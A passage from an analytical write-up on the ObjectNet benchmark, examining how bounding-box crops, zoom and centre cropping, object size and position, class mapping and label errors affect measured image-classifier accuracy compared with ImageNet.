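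That is a good defence of ObjectNet as a test of unusual situations, but it is harder to reconcile with the researchers' other claim, that ObjectNet predicts how well models will do in the real world. In ObjectNet, a chair is as likely to be assigned a pose on its back as on its feet, and a toothbrush is as likely to appear in the living room as in the bathroom. A household robot would see more toppled chairs than ImageNet contains but far fewer than ObjectNet does, so its accuracy would probably fall between its scores on the two datasets. Reviewer 2 raised a related question in the NeurIPS reviews, whether a model that did well on ObjectNet would also cope with rotated objects elsewhere, such as in a factory.

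## Cutting out the object: the bounding-box reanalysis

An ObjectNet photograph of a mug may also show a kettle, a dish rack and a roll of paper towels, and a network gets no credit if its best guess is one of those. Borji called this a major problem in an April 2020 preprint and repeated the argument in a conference paper a year later.

His objection starts from the difference between object recognition and object detection. A recognition program names the one thing shown in a picture. A detection program draws a box around each thing it finds in a whole scene and names what is in the box. Researchers use different models, training pictures and scoring methods for the two tasks. ImageNet pictures often show a single object from close up, so a network trained on them learns recognition. Barbu and colleagues called their networks "object detectors", but they were recognition networks, and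 the ObjectNet test required them to find objects in pictures of rooms. Such a network might name a mug correctly if the picture showed only the mug.

Top-5 accuracy allows for this to some degree, since a network can name the kettle, the rack and the towels and still have two guesses left for the mug. Borji accepted this, but he still didn't think crowded scenes were a suitable test for recognition networks.

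He also couldn't measure how crowded the scenes were, because nobody had labelled the other objects in ObjectNet's pictures. He wrote that these pictures appear to contain more objects than ImageNet's, but acknowledged that a fair number of ImageNet pictures show several objects too.

### The experiment

Borji had a bounding box drawn around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 photographs in the 113 overlap classes. If a photograph showed several objects of the right kind, such as chairs around a table, the box was meant to include them all. He then tested six networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, VGG-19, GoogLeNet, ResNet-152, Inception-v3 and MNASNet. Each network labelled the full photographs and then only the parts inside the boxes. He didn't retrain the networks, so any difference in the results came from the pictures.

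All six networks did much better on the boxes. In his most striking example, accuracy on bananas rose from 26.88% with the full photographs to 70.3% with the boxes, which made bananas the second-easiest class after safety pins. Safety pins were the easiest class for almost every network with or without a box, and a photograph of a lone pin in somebody's hand has little clutter to cut away.

Borji also applied fourteen kinds of distortion, such as noise and blur, to 1,130 of the photographs. The networks again did better on the boxed objects than on the full scenes.

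### Why there are two figures for the gain

Borji reports that his overall scores on the boxed objects were 10 to 15 percentage points higher than the scores Barbu and colleagues had published, and 20 to 30 points higher than his own scores on the full photographs.

The figures differ because his networks did worse on the full photographs than those of Barbu and colleagues. Their code wasn't available at the time, so he wrote his own. He suspected they had prepared the pictures differently, or had shown each network several altered copies of a picture and combined the answers, which usually raises accuracy a little.

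In his conference slides, Borji calls the comparison within his own code the fair one, and it is fair in the sense that he changed only the crop. But if something else in his code lowered the scores on full photographs, the measured gain from using the boxes would include any correction of that problem.

His published code suggests what that might have been. In Borji (2020), *ObjectNet Reanalysis and Annotations*, a script for the distortion tests has a setting for full photographs that squeezes each one into a square of 224 by 224 pixels. A mug in a tall phone photograph comes out short and wide. The usual procedure, the centre crop, shrinks the photograph without changing its proportions and then cuts off the ends. If the main experiment also squeezed the photographs, some of the 20 to 30 points came from undoing this distortion rather than from removing clutter. The code squeezes the boxes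 into squares as well, so the boxed scores may also be lower than they could have been.

### Big Transfer

Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019) also ran this comparison, with stronger networks, in *Big Transfer (BiT)*, a study of training networks on a very large collection of pictures and then adapting them to a particular task. They trained BiT-S on ImageNet's usual training pictures, BiT-M on the 14 million pictures of the full ImageNet database, and BiT-L on 300 million pictures in a collection called JFT-300M. They tested all three on ObjectNet's overlap classes, using both full photographs and Borji's boxes. The table gives the results for their largest network.

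| Version | Top-1, full photograph | Top-1, box | Top-5, full photograph | Top-5, box | Top-1 on ImageNet (all 1,000 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-S | 36.0% | 41.6% | 57.0% | 64.4% | 81.3% |
| BiT-M | 47.0% | 52.8% | 69.0% | 76.0% | 85.4% |
| BiT-L | 58.7% | 63.8% | 80.0% | 85.1% | 87.5% |

BiT-L's top-5 score of 80.0% was a record for ObjectNet at the time, almost 25 points above the previous best. But using the boxes added only 5 to 6 points to top-1 accuracy and 5 to 7 to top-5, far less than the 20 to 30 points Borji reported.

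Kolesnikov and colleagues also tested four smaller networks in each version, and the gains were similar, between 4 and 7 points on top-1, with one exception that is probably a misprint. The table of results shows a loss of 5.5 points for one of the smaller BiT-L networks, but its top-1 and top-5 scores on full photographs are identical to those of a network three times as wide.

A likely explanation for these small gains is how Kolesnikov and colleagues prepared the full photographs. They shrank each photograph until its shorter side was 512 pixels, kept its proportions, and cut out a central square of 480 by 480. A mug that takes up a quarter of the width of a tall photograph is about 128 pixels wide in their version, but only 56 pixels wide in a photograph squeezed to 224 by 224. Because the mug is already larger in their version, cutting it out and enlarging it helps less. More training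 data can't be the main reason for the small gains, because BiT-S was trained on the same pictures as Borji's networks and still gained only 5.6 points on top-1 and 7.4 on top-5.

A leaderboard provides some support for this. HyperAI's *Image Classification On Objectnet Bounding* lists a top-5 accuracy of 61.5% for ResNet-152 on the boxes, 3 points below BiT-S, and credits it to Borji's preprint. If his gain of 20 to 30 points applies to this score, his ResNet-152 scored between 31% and 42% on the full photographs, at least 15 points below BiT-S. The two experiments' results are therefore roughly the same for boxed objects but different for full photographs, which is what we would expect if Borji's code handicapped the networks on full photographs. This isn't proof, because the figure is second-hand and the networks aren't identical.

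For networks like those in the original test, a gain of 10 to 15 points seems more believable than 20 to 30. The gain may be nearer 5 for networks that take larger pictures as input.

### What the box changes

Cropping to the box removes the other objects, so a network can no longer be marked wrong for correctly naming one of them. It also removes the surroundings, which might have suggested a wrong answer. Because the program enlarges the cropped area to fill the picture, the network also gets more detail of the object. Borji attributes the improvement to removing the other objects and the surroundings. He thinks single objects vary less than whole scenes, and that the networks had trained on less cluttered pictures.

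The BiT results suggest that naming the wrong object wasn't the main problem. Suppose a network's best guess for the photograph is "kettle" and its second is "mug". A box that removes the kettle turns a wrong answer into a right one on top-1, but changes nothing on top-5, where the answer was already right. If most of the gain came from cases like this, boxes should help top-1 more than top-5. In all fourteen of the networks with usable figures, they helped top-5 at least as much. In many photographs, then, "mug" wasn't among the first five guesses until the researchers cut the mug out. (The argument isn't watertight, because one kettle can take up several guesses if the network also tries "teapot", "coffeepot" and so on.)

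Surroundings can cause a network to mislabel an object even when the object is large. Kolesnikov and colleagues cut 81 objects out of photographs and pasted each onto 41 unrelated backgrounds, such as a street at night or an underwater scene. The object's longest side was always 80% of the picture's width. They noticed that networks trained only on ImageNet sometimes output labels for things that weren't in the picture but would have suited the background, while BiT-L tended to label the pasted object correctly. They describe this as an impression from examples and don't count how often it happened.

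It would be possible to separate these effects on ObjectNet with Borji's boxes. One could black out everything outside the box but leave the object at its original size, which would remove the clutter without adding detail. One could also enlarge the photograph around the object while leaving some of the surroundings in view. (Later researchers did vary the zoom, with surprising results.)

### Was clutter a flaw in the test or part of it?

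Borji considered clutter a flaw in ObjectNet. The dataset was supposed to show whether networks can recognise a chair from an unusual angle, and a network's answer doesn't properly test this if it names the table next to the chair. Borji compares the boxes to how people look around a room, moving their eyes from one object to the next rather than taking in the whole scene at once. A network shown one object at a time is in a more similar position. If he is right, the score with boxes is the fair one.

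The opposing view is that the boxes make the test too easy. Barbu and colleagues chose backgrounds at random as one of their three controls, and cropping to a tight box removes most of the background. It also centers the object and makes it fill the frame, which is how people photograph things for the web. So cropping restores part of the capture bias that ObjectNet was built to remove. The person who drew the box also already knew what the object was, whereas a household robot looking for a mug has nobody to draw a box around the mug. People decide for themselves where to look as they move their eyes from object to object.

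If the score is meant to show how well a network would do in somebody's home, the full photograph is the better test, since homes are cluttered and a system that can't find a mug will fail there. A developer could add a detection program to find objects first, but then the detector's mistakes should count too.

Borji's objection is strong against the claim that the three controls caused the drop in accuracy. Clutter wasn't one of them, and the choice of room seems to have made little difference after accounting for chance. So most of the accuracy recovered by cropping to the boxes probably comes from things the researchers didn't control, mainly clutter and the size of the object in the frame. A recovery of 10 to 15 points would be about a quarter to a third of the original drop of 40 to 45.

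Borji didn't want to discard context altogether. A network that relies on a monitor to recognise a keyboard will sometimes fail when the keyboard is alone, but people use context too, and it partly explains why neural networks do as well as they do. As a compromise, he proposed giving the network the full, cluttered picture with a box showing which object to name. The network wouldn't have to search for the object, but the surroundings could still help or mislead it.

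Borji also ran a small experiment on whether surroundings help when a network has trained with them. He took 100 pictures for each of ten classes, including chairs, cars and sheep, from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which people have marked the objects. He trained one network on full pictures, one on boxed objects and one on objects cut out along their outlines and placed on a dark background. He concluded that accuracy improved as he cut more tightly around the object. But each network had only 700 training pictures and 300 test pictures, and all three had first trained on ImageNet, which may have given them an advantage with isolated objects. He said the result needed checking on a larger scale and that the role of context was "still not clear".

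### The gap that remains

Even with the boxes, the networks did much worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. Borji estimated that adding the largest gain he had measured, about 30 points, to the published scores would still leave a gap of at least 15 points. He concluded that ObjectNet is considerably harder than ImageNet for reasons other than clutter, and mentioned its wider range of viewpoints, rotations, partly hidden objects and unusual designs. Some of the remaining errors may come from wrong or easily confused labels, which he noticed while working through the photographs.

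Subtracting 30 points from a drop of 40 to 45 leaves 10 to 15, so "at least 15" holds only at the upper end. But adding 30 points greatly overstated the improvement, because he had measured that gain from his own lower scores and was adding it to Barbu and colleagues' higher ones. His boxed scores exceeded theirs by only 10 to 15 points, which leaves a gap of 25 to 35 points.

BiT-S was 45 points less accurate on full ObjectNet photographs than on ImageNet, and 40 points less accurate when the photographs were cropped to the object's bounding box. For BiT-L, the gaps were 29 and 24 points. The ImageNet figures cover all 1,000 classes, which are slightly easier on average than the 113 that overlap with ObjectNet, so the real gaps are probably a little smaller.

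None of these comparisons crops the pictures from both datasets. Borji drew his new scores over Barbu and colleagues' original chart, leaving their ImageNet scores unchanged, and doesn't report cropping any ImageNet pictures. He could have in principle, since ImageNet's *Download the Object Bounding Boxes* offers boxes for more than 3,000 categories, with about 150 pictures of each. The gap between the datasets would be larger than the figures above if cropping also raised accuracy on ImageNet, and smaller if it lowered accuracy because some objects are easier to recognise in their usual surroundings. The effect is probably modest, since many ImageNet pictures already show one object close up, but it would have been easy to check.

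Borji had suggested another way to make the test fair, running object detectors on the full photographs, and he tried it two years later. In *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection*, Borji (2022) assembled ObjectNet_D, a set of 5,875 ObjectNet photographs, each with one box, from 29 classes that also occur in COCO. He tested two leading detectors on it, EfficientDet and DetectoRS, both trained on COCO. Unlike the ImageNet networks, these detectors had learned to find objects in crowded scenes.

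Object detectors also did badly. EfficientDet's average precision, a score that false alarms lower, fell from 51.2 on COCO to 23.9 on ObjectNet_D, and DetectoRS's fell from 49.1 to 20.3. Object size doesn't explain the drop, because almost all the objects in ObjectNet_D are large by COCO's definition. On large objects alone, the two detectors' scores fell from about 65 to 25 and 22, respectively. Borji attributed the drop partly to unusual viewpoints and backgrounds.

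However, the comparison probably exaggerates the detectors' difficulties. ObjectNet_D has only one marked object per photograph, so if a detector correctly finds a bowl next to the marked mug, the bowl would presumably count as a false alarm. In COCO, people tried to mark every object of the listed kinds. Still, these false alarms are unlikely to account for a fall of 40 points on large objects, and training on cluttered scenes didn't make these detectors reliable on ObjectNet's photographs.

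## Zoom, position and the centre crop

Borji's boxes changed how much of each photograph the networks received, but the standard test procedure had already done so. Most classifiers take a small square picture as input, so a program first has to cut down each phone photograph.

*ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) traces the usual method back to AlexNet in 2012. The method shrinks the photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels long, then keeps only the middle 224 by 224 pixels. A tall phone photograph with sides in the ratio 9:16 shrinks to 256 by 455 pixels, and the crop keeps about 43% of that. It removes roughly the top and bottom quarters, along with a thin strip on each side. The crop keeps about 57% of a 4:3 photograph and 77% of a square one.

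This centre crop suits ImageNet, where the object is usually large and near the middle. In a tall phone photograph, the crop may cut off part or all of an object near the top or bottom. An object in the middle stays in the picture but may be very small. A mug a quarter as wide as the photograph is 64 pixels wide in the final 224-pixel-wide picture.

### The best of 324 crops

Taesiri and colleagues wanted to know how many photographs a network could label correctly if somebody chose the framing for it. They resized each photograph to 36 scales, with the shorter side ranging from 10 to 1,024 pixels. At each scale they divided the photograph into a three-by-three grid and cut out a 224-by-224-pixel square centred on each cell, filling any area beyond the photograph's edge with black. This produced 36 × 9 = 324 versions of each photograph. A square shows less than a quarter of the photograph's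 width at the largest scale, while at the smallest it shows the whole photograph, 10 pixels on its shorter side, surrounded by black.

They counted a photograph as solved if the network labelled at least one of its 324 versions correctly. Besides four older networks, they tested ViT-B/32, which divides a picture into patches and compares them with one another, and CLIP ViT-L/14, a vision-language model that OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web.

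| Network | ObjectNet, one crop | ObjectNet, best of 324 | ImageNet, one crop | ImageNet, best of 324 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 14.23% | 59.65% | 56.16% | 90.03% |
| VGG-16 | 28.32% | 71.85% | 71.37% | 95.30% |
| ResNet-18 | 27.59% | 71.44% | 69.45% | 95.15% |
| ResNet-50 | 36.18% | 76.83% | 75.75% | 96.78% |
| ViT-B/32 | 30.89% | 79.28% | 75.75% | 97.19% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 66.32% | 93.13% | 75.03% | 96.78% |

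With the right crop, ResNet-50 could correctly classify more than twice as many ObjectNet photographs, and the gap between its accuracy on ObjectNet and on ImageNet shrank from 40 points to 20. AlexNet, by then eleven years old, could correctly classify 90% of ImageNet with the right crop. Taesiri and colleagues suggest that newer networks may be better mainly at finding the right part of a picture, and less so at describing what is there.

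### Why this isn't an accuracy

An accuracy score allows one guess per photograph, but the best of 324 allows up to 324. On ImageNet, with its 1,000 labels, a program that gave a different random label each time would solve 32.4% of the pictures. On ObjectNet's 113 overlap classes, the same program would have enough guesses to name every class and would score 100%. (Taesiri and colleagues write that ObjectNet has 313 classes here, which is the size of the full dataset. But they put random guessing with 36 crops at 31.85%, which matches 36 divided by 113. With 313 classes it would be 11.5%.)

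Networks stay below 100% because their predictions aren't random and they often give overlapping crops the same label. But when a network's confidence is low, its prediction changes with the framing, and one of the predictions may be correct by chance.

An experiment in the paper's appendix suggests that this happens a lot. Taesiri and colleagues blacked out the main objects in ImageNet pictures, leaving only the background. ViT-B/32 still gave the missing object's label for 9.72% of the pictures with one crop, and for 39.70% with the best of many crops. They take this as evidence that backgrounds hold useful clues, and some surely do. But zooming can't bring back a missing object, so the extra 30 points must come from background clues or luck, and some of the gain on ObjectNet probably does too.

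To answer the objection about luck, Taesiri and colleagues had a program pick the 36 most useful crops for each network and dataset. With these crops alone, AlexNet could solve 85.19% of ImageNet, far above the 3.6% for random guessing. The evidence is weaker for ObjectNet, where ResNet-50 reached 69.60% but random guessing with 36 crops gives 31.85%. The program also chose the crops using the same photographs on which they were then scored, which favoured crops that had succeeded there by luck.

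The larger problem is that picking the best crop requires knowing the label. Taesiri and colleagues also tried methods that don't need the label, but these gained far less. Averaging a network's predictions over many enlarged crops raised ViT-B/32's accuracy on ObjectNet by 3 points but lowered ResNet-50's by 2 and CLIP's by 8.

They also modified MEMO, a method that adjusts the network slightly for each new photograph to make its average prediction over 16 altered copies more confident. MEMO's original alterations, which include rotations and colour changes, raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 35.92% to 38.38%. Using random enlarged crops instead raised it to 38.85%, about half a point more.

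The upper limit for ResNet-50 is 41 points above its ordinary score, and the practical methods recovered about 3. The accuracy lost to bad framing on ObjectNet is somewhere between these figures. The gain of 10 to 15 points from Borji's boxes is a better guide to that loss than either, because with a box the network gets only one guess.

### Position, size and clutter

Taesiri and colleagues also scored each of the nine positions by counting the photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly from that position at one or more scales. The worst position scored about 23 points below the centre on ObjectNet, but at most about 5 points below it on ImageNet. They attribute ObjectNet's centre bias to the shape of its photographs, which have sides in the ratio 2:3 or 9:16. Someone who points a phone at a mug on a counter gets the mug in the middle, with cupboards above and floor below. ObjectNet's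 app may have added to the bias, since workers had to line the object up with a box on the screen.

In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) measured the bounding boxes in ImageNet's validation images and found that most objects there are also close to the centre and few are in the corners. The objects covered about half of the picture on average. A corner crop of such a picture still contains a good part of the object, but a corner crop of a tall photograph with a small mug in the middle may contain none of it. The 23 points therefore reflect both the small size of ObjectNet's objects and their position.

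A network could score higher on ObjectNet just by getting better at zooming in on the middle of the image. Taesiri and colleagues warn that researchers could mistake the higher score for progress at recognising objects in unusual poses.

Networks trained on ImageNet improved on ObjectNet as Taesiri and colleagues enlarged the photographs before taking the centre crop. CLIP did best at the standard scale and got worse when they zoomed in or out. They suggest that CLIP already does something like zooming internally, so zooming again beforehand only harms its performance. They also suggest that CLIP needs some background and struggles with tightly cropped objects. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because enlarging the middle of a photograph always removes some of what surrounds it.

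For the other networks, part of the benefit may come from correcting a mismatch between training and testing. In training, a program usually cuts a random piece out of each picture and enlarges it, while in testing it shrinks the picture and takes the middle. Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* that objects therefore appear at different sizes in training and testing. They found that testing at a higher resolution improved ObjectNet scores for a wide range of models.

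Taesiri and colleagues, like Borji, attribute much of ObjectNet's difficulty to clutter, but they also tried to measure the clutter by counting objects with a program that can detect 1,203 kinds. For the same classes, the program found significantly more objects per picture in ObjectNet than in ImageNet (p = 0.02 and 0.04 at two settings).

With thousands of photographs, however, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. If the comparison used all the ObjectNet photographs in the overlap classes and 50 ImageNet pictures per class, a p-value of 0.02 would mean that a random ObjectNet photograph has only about a 51% chance of containing more objects than a random ImageNet picture, counting ties as half, where 50% would mean no difference. The program may have missed objects in ObjectNet's photographs, since Borji later found that detectors do badly on them. Still, the count gives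 more reason to suspect the size of the objects than the number of other things in the room.

### Cropping ImageNet in the same way

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) cropped ImageNet's pictures too. They relabelled all 50,000 validation images, drew a box around every object that a viewer would notice at once, and cut out each box. This gave 96,051 crops, each covering a third of its original picture on average.

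Accuracy fell sharply on the crops. EVA-02, a leading network trained to give ImageNet's labels, was right on 91.4% of the full pictures but 58.0% of the crops. SigLIP2-g, a vision-language model, fell from 89.0% to 71.4%, and Gemma 4, a general-purpose model that handles text and images, fell from 75.4% to 59.7%. Many of the crops show small background objects that blur when enlarged. But even when Volkov and colleagues used only the largest object in each picture, accuracy fell by 10.8 points for EVA-02, 6.8 for SigLIP2-g and 5.6 for Gemma 4.

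They also cut looser crops, extending each box in all directions as far as possible without touching another box. These crops covered 82% of the picture on average and contained exactly one labelled object. EVA-02 scored 77.8% on them, well above its score on the tight crops.

Some of these losses come from the scoring. A third of the full pictures have several correct labels, any of which counts, while a crop usually has only one. If a picture shows a dog and a ball, the answer "ball" is correct for the full picture but wrong for the crop of the dog. Volkov and colleagues attribute the especially large losses of networks like EVA-02 to training on full pictures, which rarely show a small object cropped tightly.

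Tight crops helped on ObjectNet and hurt on ImageNet, probably because networks do best when objects appear at about the same size, and with about as much background, as in the training pictures. Cropping an ObjectNet photograph brings a small object closer to that framing. The typical ImageNet picture is already framed that way, so cropping mostly removes background that the network could have used.

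This also changes the estimate of the gap that remains after cropping. BiT-S was 40 points less accurate on ObjectNet objects cropped to their boxes than on full ImageNet pictures. Volkov and colleagues tested networks of the same kind, which lost 9 to 11 points on ImageNet when they saw only the largest object. If BiT-S lost as much, its gap with both datasets cropped would be about 30 points, or somewhat more allowing for the stricter scoring.

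### Moving and resizing one object at a time

Cropping changes an object's size, position and background together. To separate these effects, Fatima and colleagues cut the objects out of ImageNet's validation pictures along their bounding boxes and had an image-editing program fill the holes with plausible background. Then they pasted each object back at one of three sizes, in the centre or the top right corner, on its own background or one from another picture. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 that scores 80.2% on the original pictures.

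| Object's share of the picture | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Random background, centre | Random background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 (56 by 56 pixels) | 45.8% | 36.7% | 11.8% | 6.8% |
| About 1/7 (84 by 84) | 62.2% | 56.8% | 23.4% | 24.2% |
| 1/4 (112 by 112) | 72.4% | 70.2% | 55.9% | 55.6% |

The object's size mattered far more than its position. Moving the object into the corner lowered this network's accuracy by at most 9 points, but shrinking it from a quarter of the picture to a sixteenth lowered accuracy by 27 points on the object's own background and by at least 44 on a random one. Swapping the background also reduced accuracy more for a small object in the centre (34 points) than for a large one (17 points).

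The 64-pixel mug falls between the two smaller sizes, so small objects alone could cause a substantial drop in accuracy on ObjectNet, even without unusual poses. The columns for random backgrounds probably overstate the problem, because a mug in a bedroom is less out of place than a dog pasted onto a geyser, and the pasted rectangles have visible edges that a real photograph wouldn't have.

Further training can reduce these failures. Fatima and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 further on equal numbers of pictures from all twelve combinations and tested it on new ones. Accuracy in the hardest case, a small object in the corner of a random background, rose from 6.8% to 54.5%. The test pictures were made by the same process as the training pictures, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with pasted rectangles. Another ResNet-50 was trained with a general recipe of stronger image alterations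 that didn't target these cases. This made it worse at recognising objects in the corner of a random background, at all three sizes.

SI-Score, a set of artificial pictures that Djolonga and colleagues introduced, also varies rotation. Yung, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) describe in *SI-Score* how the researchers cut 614 objects from 62 classes out of photographs, this time along their outlines, and pasted them onto 867 uncluttered nature backgrounds. They then changed one property at a time.

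The pictures that varied size showed each object upright in the centre, covering from 1% to 100% of the picture. Those that varied position showed it covering 20% of the picture at each of 441 locations on a grid. Those that varied rotation kept it in the centre and turned it in steps of 20 degrees, at four sizes. There were 611,608 pictures in total.

Yung and colleagues found that networks with similar ImageNet scores can differ in how well they handle changes in an object's size, position and rotation. They compared two versions of ResNet-50 that rescale numbers between layers differently, one using GroupNorm and the other using the more common BatchNorm. The GroupNorm version did better on small objects, while the BatchNorm version did better on objects that filled at least 40% of the picture. The GroupNorm version also lost less accuracy when objects moved away from its best position,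 and seemed slightly less sensitive to rotation. Vision transformers, the family that includes ViT-B/32, coped better with objects near the edge than BiT networks of similar ImageNet accuracy. A small CLIP model was slightly less sensitive to position than a ResNet-50 that scored more than 10 points higher on ImageNet.

Djolonga and colleagues had already found that networks become less sensitive to size, position and rotation as they get larger and train on more pictures. A larger model could therefore score better on ObjectNet because it is less sensitive to any of the three.

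SI-Score's rotations are all in-plane, however, so the set doesn't test objects turned in depth, as many of ObjectNet's are.

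## Which answers count as correct: class mapping and label errors

Scoring a network on ObjectNet requires matching ImageNet's labels to ObjectNet's classes, two lists that different people drew up for different purposes. ImageNet's 1,000 labels cover some things in great detail and leave others out, while ObjectNet's 313 classes are mostly ordinary words for household objects. A class mapping specifies which of a model's outputs count as correct for each ObjectNet class. Changing the mapping can turn a wrong answer into a right one for the same network and photograph.

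### Matching the two lists

ObjectNet and ImageNet both have a label for bananas, but ImageNet has none for an ordinary chair. It has labels for folding chairs, rocking chairs and barber chairs, so somebody has to decide which of these count as correct for a photograph of a kitchen chair. ImageNet has two labels for ObjectNet's laptops, "laptop" and "notebook computer", which mean the same thing. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) accepts either label in place of the other.

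Sometimes the same word means different things in ImageNet and ObjectNet. ImageNet took its labels from WordNet, a dictionary with a separate entry for each sense of a word. ImageNet's "cup" comes from the entry for a kind of punch, and its "plate" from the entry for a main course. *CHiLS* (Novack, McAuley and colleagues, 2023) sorted ObjectNet classes into broad groups based on ImageNet's hierarchy, so the drinking cup became the only class in the "beverage" group.

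The pictures in ImageNet don't always match the dictionary definitions of their classes. Volkov and colleagues found that the class "ear", defined as a spike of grain, consists overwhelmingly of pictures of corn. Matching ObjectNet's classes to ImageNet's therefore requires looking at the pictures as well as the names. If ImageNet's plates usually have food on them, that might help explain why ResNet-152 recognised fewer than 5% of ObjectNet's plates, but nobody seems to have tested this.

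### One photograph, several verdicts

Suppose a photograph shows a wooden kitchen chair lying on its back next to a table, and ObjectNet's label is "chair". An ImageNet network gives 24% of its confidence to "dining table", 18% to "park bench", 15% to "folding chair" and 12% to "rocking chair", with the rest spread thinly over other labels. Suppose also that the mapping counts both kinds of chair as "chair" and the park bench as "bench", and that ObjectNet has no class for dining tables.

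| Scoring rule | Answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess among all 1,000 labels | Dining table, 24% | Wrong |
| Five best guesses among all 1,000 labels | Include folding chair and rocking chair | Right |
| Mapped labels only, each class gets its highest label's score | Bench, 18% (chair has 15%) | Wrong |
| Mapped labels only, each class gets the sum of its labels' scores | Chair, 27% (bench has 18%) | Right |
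| Best guess among all 1,000 labels, any object in the picture counts | Dining table, 24% | Right |

A vision-language model such as CLIP can compare the photograph with any list of names, so the tester can also choose the list. Given the names of the 113 overlap classes, the model may well answer "chair", but given all 313, it may answer wrongly because one of the 200 added names fits the picture slightly better. The longer list can never help a model that picks the best-matching name, since it only adds wrong answers.

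Limiting an ImageNet network's choice to mapped labels removes some of the wrong answers it could give. If each class gets the score of its highest-scoring label, the limit can't make a correct answer wrong, because a label that outscored all 999 others also outscores those that remain. It can only correct mistakes, so it tends to help most where a network makes the most mistakes. Suppose a network is wrong on 70% of ObjectNet photographs and 30% of ImageNet pictures, and the limit corrects one mistake in five on both. ObjectNet accuracy then rises by 14 points and ImageNet accuracy by 6, so the gap shrinks by 8 points. If each class instead gets the sum of its labels' scores, the effect is less predictable, because a wrong class with many labels can also overtake the right one.

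The one-in-five figure is invented. Nobody seems to have published scores for the original six networks under each of these rules, so we don't know how much of the original drop depends on the mapping.

### What evaluators did

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models on ObjectNet. They restricted each model's predictions to the classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. The models still did much worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet pictures of the same classes, so competition from unrelated labels can't fully explain the drop in accuracy.

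Matching classes to ImageNet's labels was harder for another of their test sets, which contains video frames with broad classes such as "person". ImageNet has hardly any labels for people, so the score for "person" was based on its labels for baseball players, bridegrooms and scuba divers. A network shown a woman reading a newspaper has no good way to give the right answer.

OpenAI measured how much the choice of class names affects CLIP's accuracy. It first gave CLIP ImageNet's class names and pooled the results where several names belonged to one class in the test set. Switching to each test set's own names raised accuracy on ObjectNet by 2.3 points. The average gain over seven test sets was 5 points, but most of that came from a few sets whose classes match ImageNet's poorly.

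The 2.3 points suggest that ObjectNet's overlap classes match ImageNet's reasonably well, at least for a model that can interpret the class names. They don't measure what the original networks lost, because a network trained on ImageNet's labels can't switch to other names.

Class names affect accuracy far more when they are vague. Novack and colleagues replaced ObjectNet's classes with eleven broad ones, such as "equipment", which covered laptops, tennis rackets and remote controls. CLIP classified 53.1% of the photographs correctly when given only the broad names. The researchers then gave CLIP the original, specific names and converted its answers to the broad classes, so that "laptop" counted as "equipment". Their method also took into account how well the broad name fitted the picture, and it raised accuracy to 85.3%.

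(These scores aren't comparable with ordinary ObjectNet results, since a random guess among eleven classes is right 9% of the time.)

The improvement depended on using the right specific names. When Novack and colleagues asked the language model GPT-3 to list ten kinds of each broad class, accuracy rose by only 0.4 points. For "equipment", GPT-3 had listed garden tools such as hoes and rakes. The photographs and the model were the same in each case, so the difference between 53% and 85% came entirely from the words used to ask the question.

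### Wrong labels and overlapping classes

Even a perfect mapping doesn't help if ObjectNet's own label is wrong or if two of its labels fit the same object. Borji found both problems while drawing his bounding boxes. Besides the wrong labels, he listed groups of classes that are often confused with one another:

- bath towel, full-sized towel, bed sheet, and dishrag or hand towel
- sandal, men's dress shoe and running shoe
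- T-shirt, dress, sweater, suit jacket and skirt
- ruler, spatula, pen and match
- padlock and combination lock
- envelope and letter

These groups mix different kinds of difficulty. A combination lock on a locker is usually also a padlock, so both answers are correct and the score depends on which class the worker photographed it for. A folded bath towel may be impossible to tell from any other large towel. But a network that confuses a ruler with a matchstick because both are long and thin has made a real mistake. Correcting the labels would help with the locks and perhaps the towels, but not with rulers mistaken for matchsticks.

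Some photographs have correct labels that are nearly impossible to guess. Borji mentions a printer in dim light, a fan that looks different because it is spinning, and a pet food container that people can identify only by reading the writing on it. He didn't count how often any of these problems occur, and he chose his examples because they were striking, so we can't infer much from them about the dataset as a whole.

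### Several right answers in one photograph

"Dining table" correctly described part of the invented photograph, yet most scoring rules marked it wrong. Top-5 accuracy only partly fixes this because, as Borji points out, all five guesses may name other things in the room. It can also be too lenient. ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, so a network that can't tell them apart can list all five and be sure of a point on any turtle photo.

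He prefers multi-label accuracy, in which people first list every object in the picture and any of those names counts as correct. This measure has a weakness too, since it doesn't check which object the network's answer was based on. If a network mistakes the toppled chair for a table, its answer still counts as correct when there is also a table behind the chair. Nobody had made such lists for ObjectNet, so he reported only top-1 and top-5 accuracy.

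Volkov and colleagues measured how much a model's ImageNet score depends on which object counts as correct. On 16,666 pictures with more than one correct label, EVA-02, the leading ImageNet network, gave the label of the largest object in 58.8% of cases and some correct label in 91.1%. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, did so in 51.2% and 77.2%. Accepting only one object can therefore lower a model's score on crowded pictures by 26 to 32 points, because correct labels for other objects in the picture are marked wrong.

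EVA-02 loses very little of this on ImageNet's original test, which accepts only one label per picture. Its accuracy there was 91.3% on the 48,114 pictures that contain at least one object from ImageNet's list. Even if it got every picture with a single correct label right, it must also have given the original label in at least 75% of the pictures with several. This is well above the 58.8% for the largest object. EVA-02 has apparently learned which of several true answers ImageNet tends to want. (Sometimes these are two names for one object, such as "wall clock" and "analog clock".)

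That knowledge is of little use on ObjectNet, where the label is whichever object the worker agreed to photograph. Part of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from networks that correctly named an object in the photograph, but not the labelled one. Kolesnikov and colleagues got only small gains from cropping to the labelled object, which suggests that this part of the drop is modest, at least for their networks.

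### How many of ObjectNet's labels are wrong?

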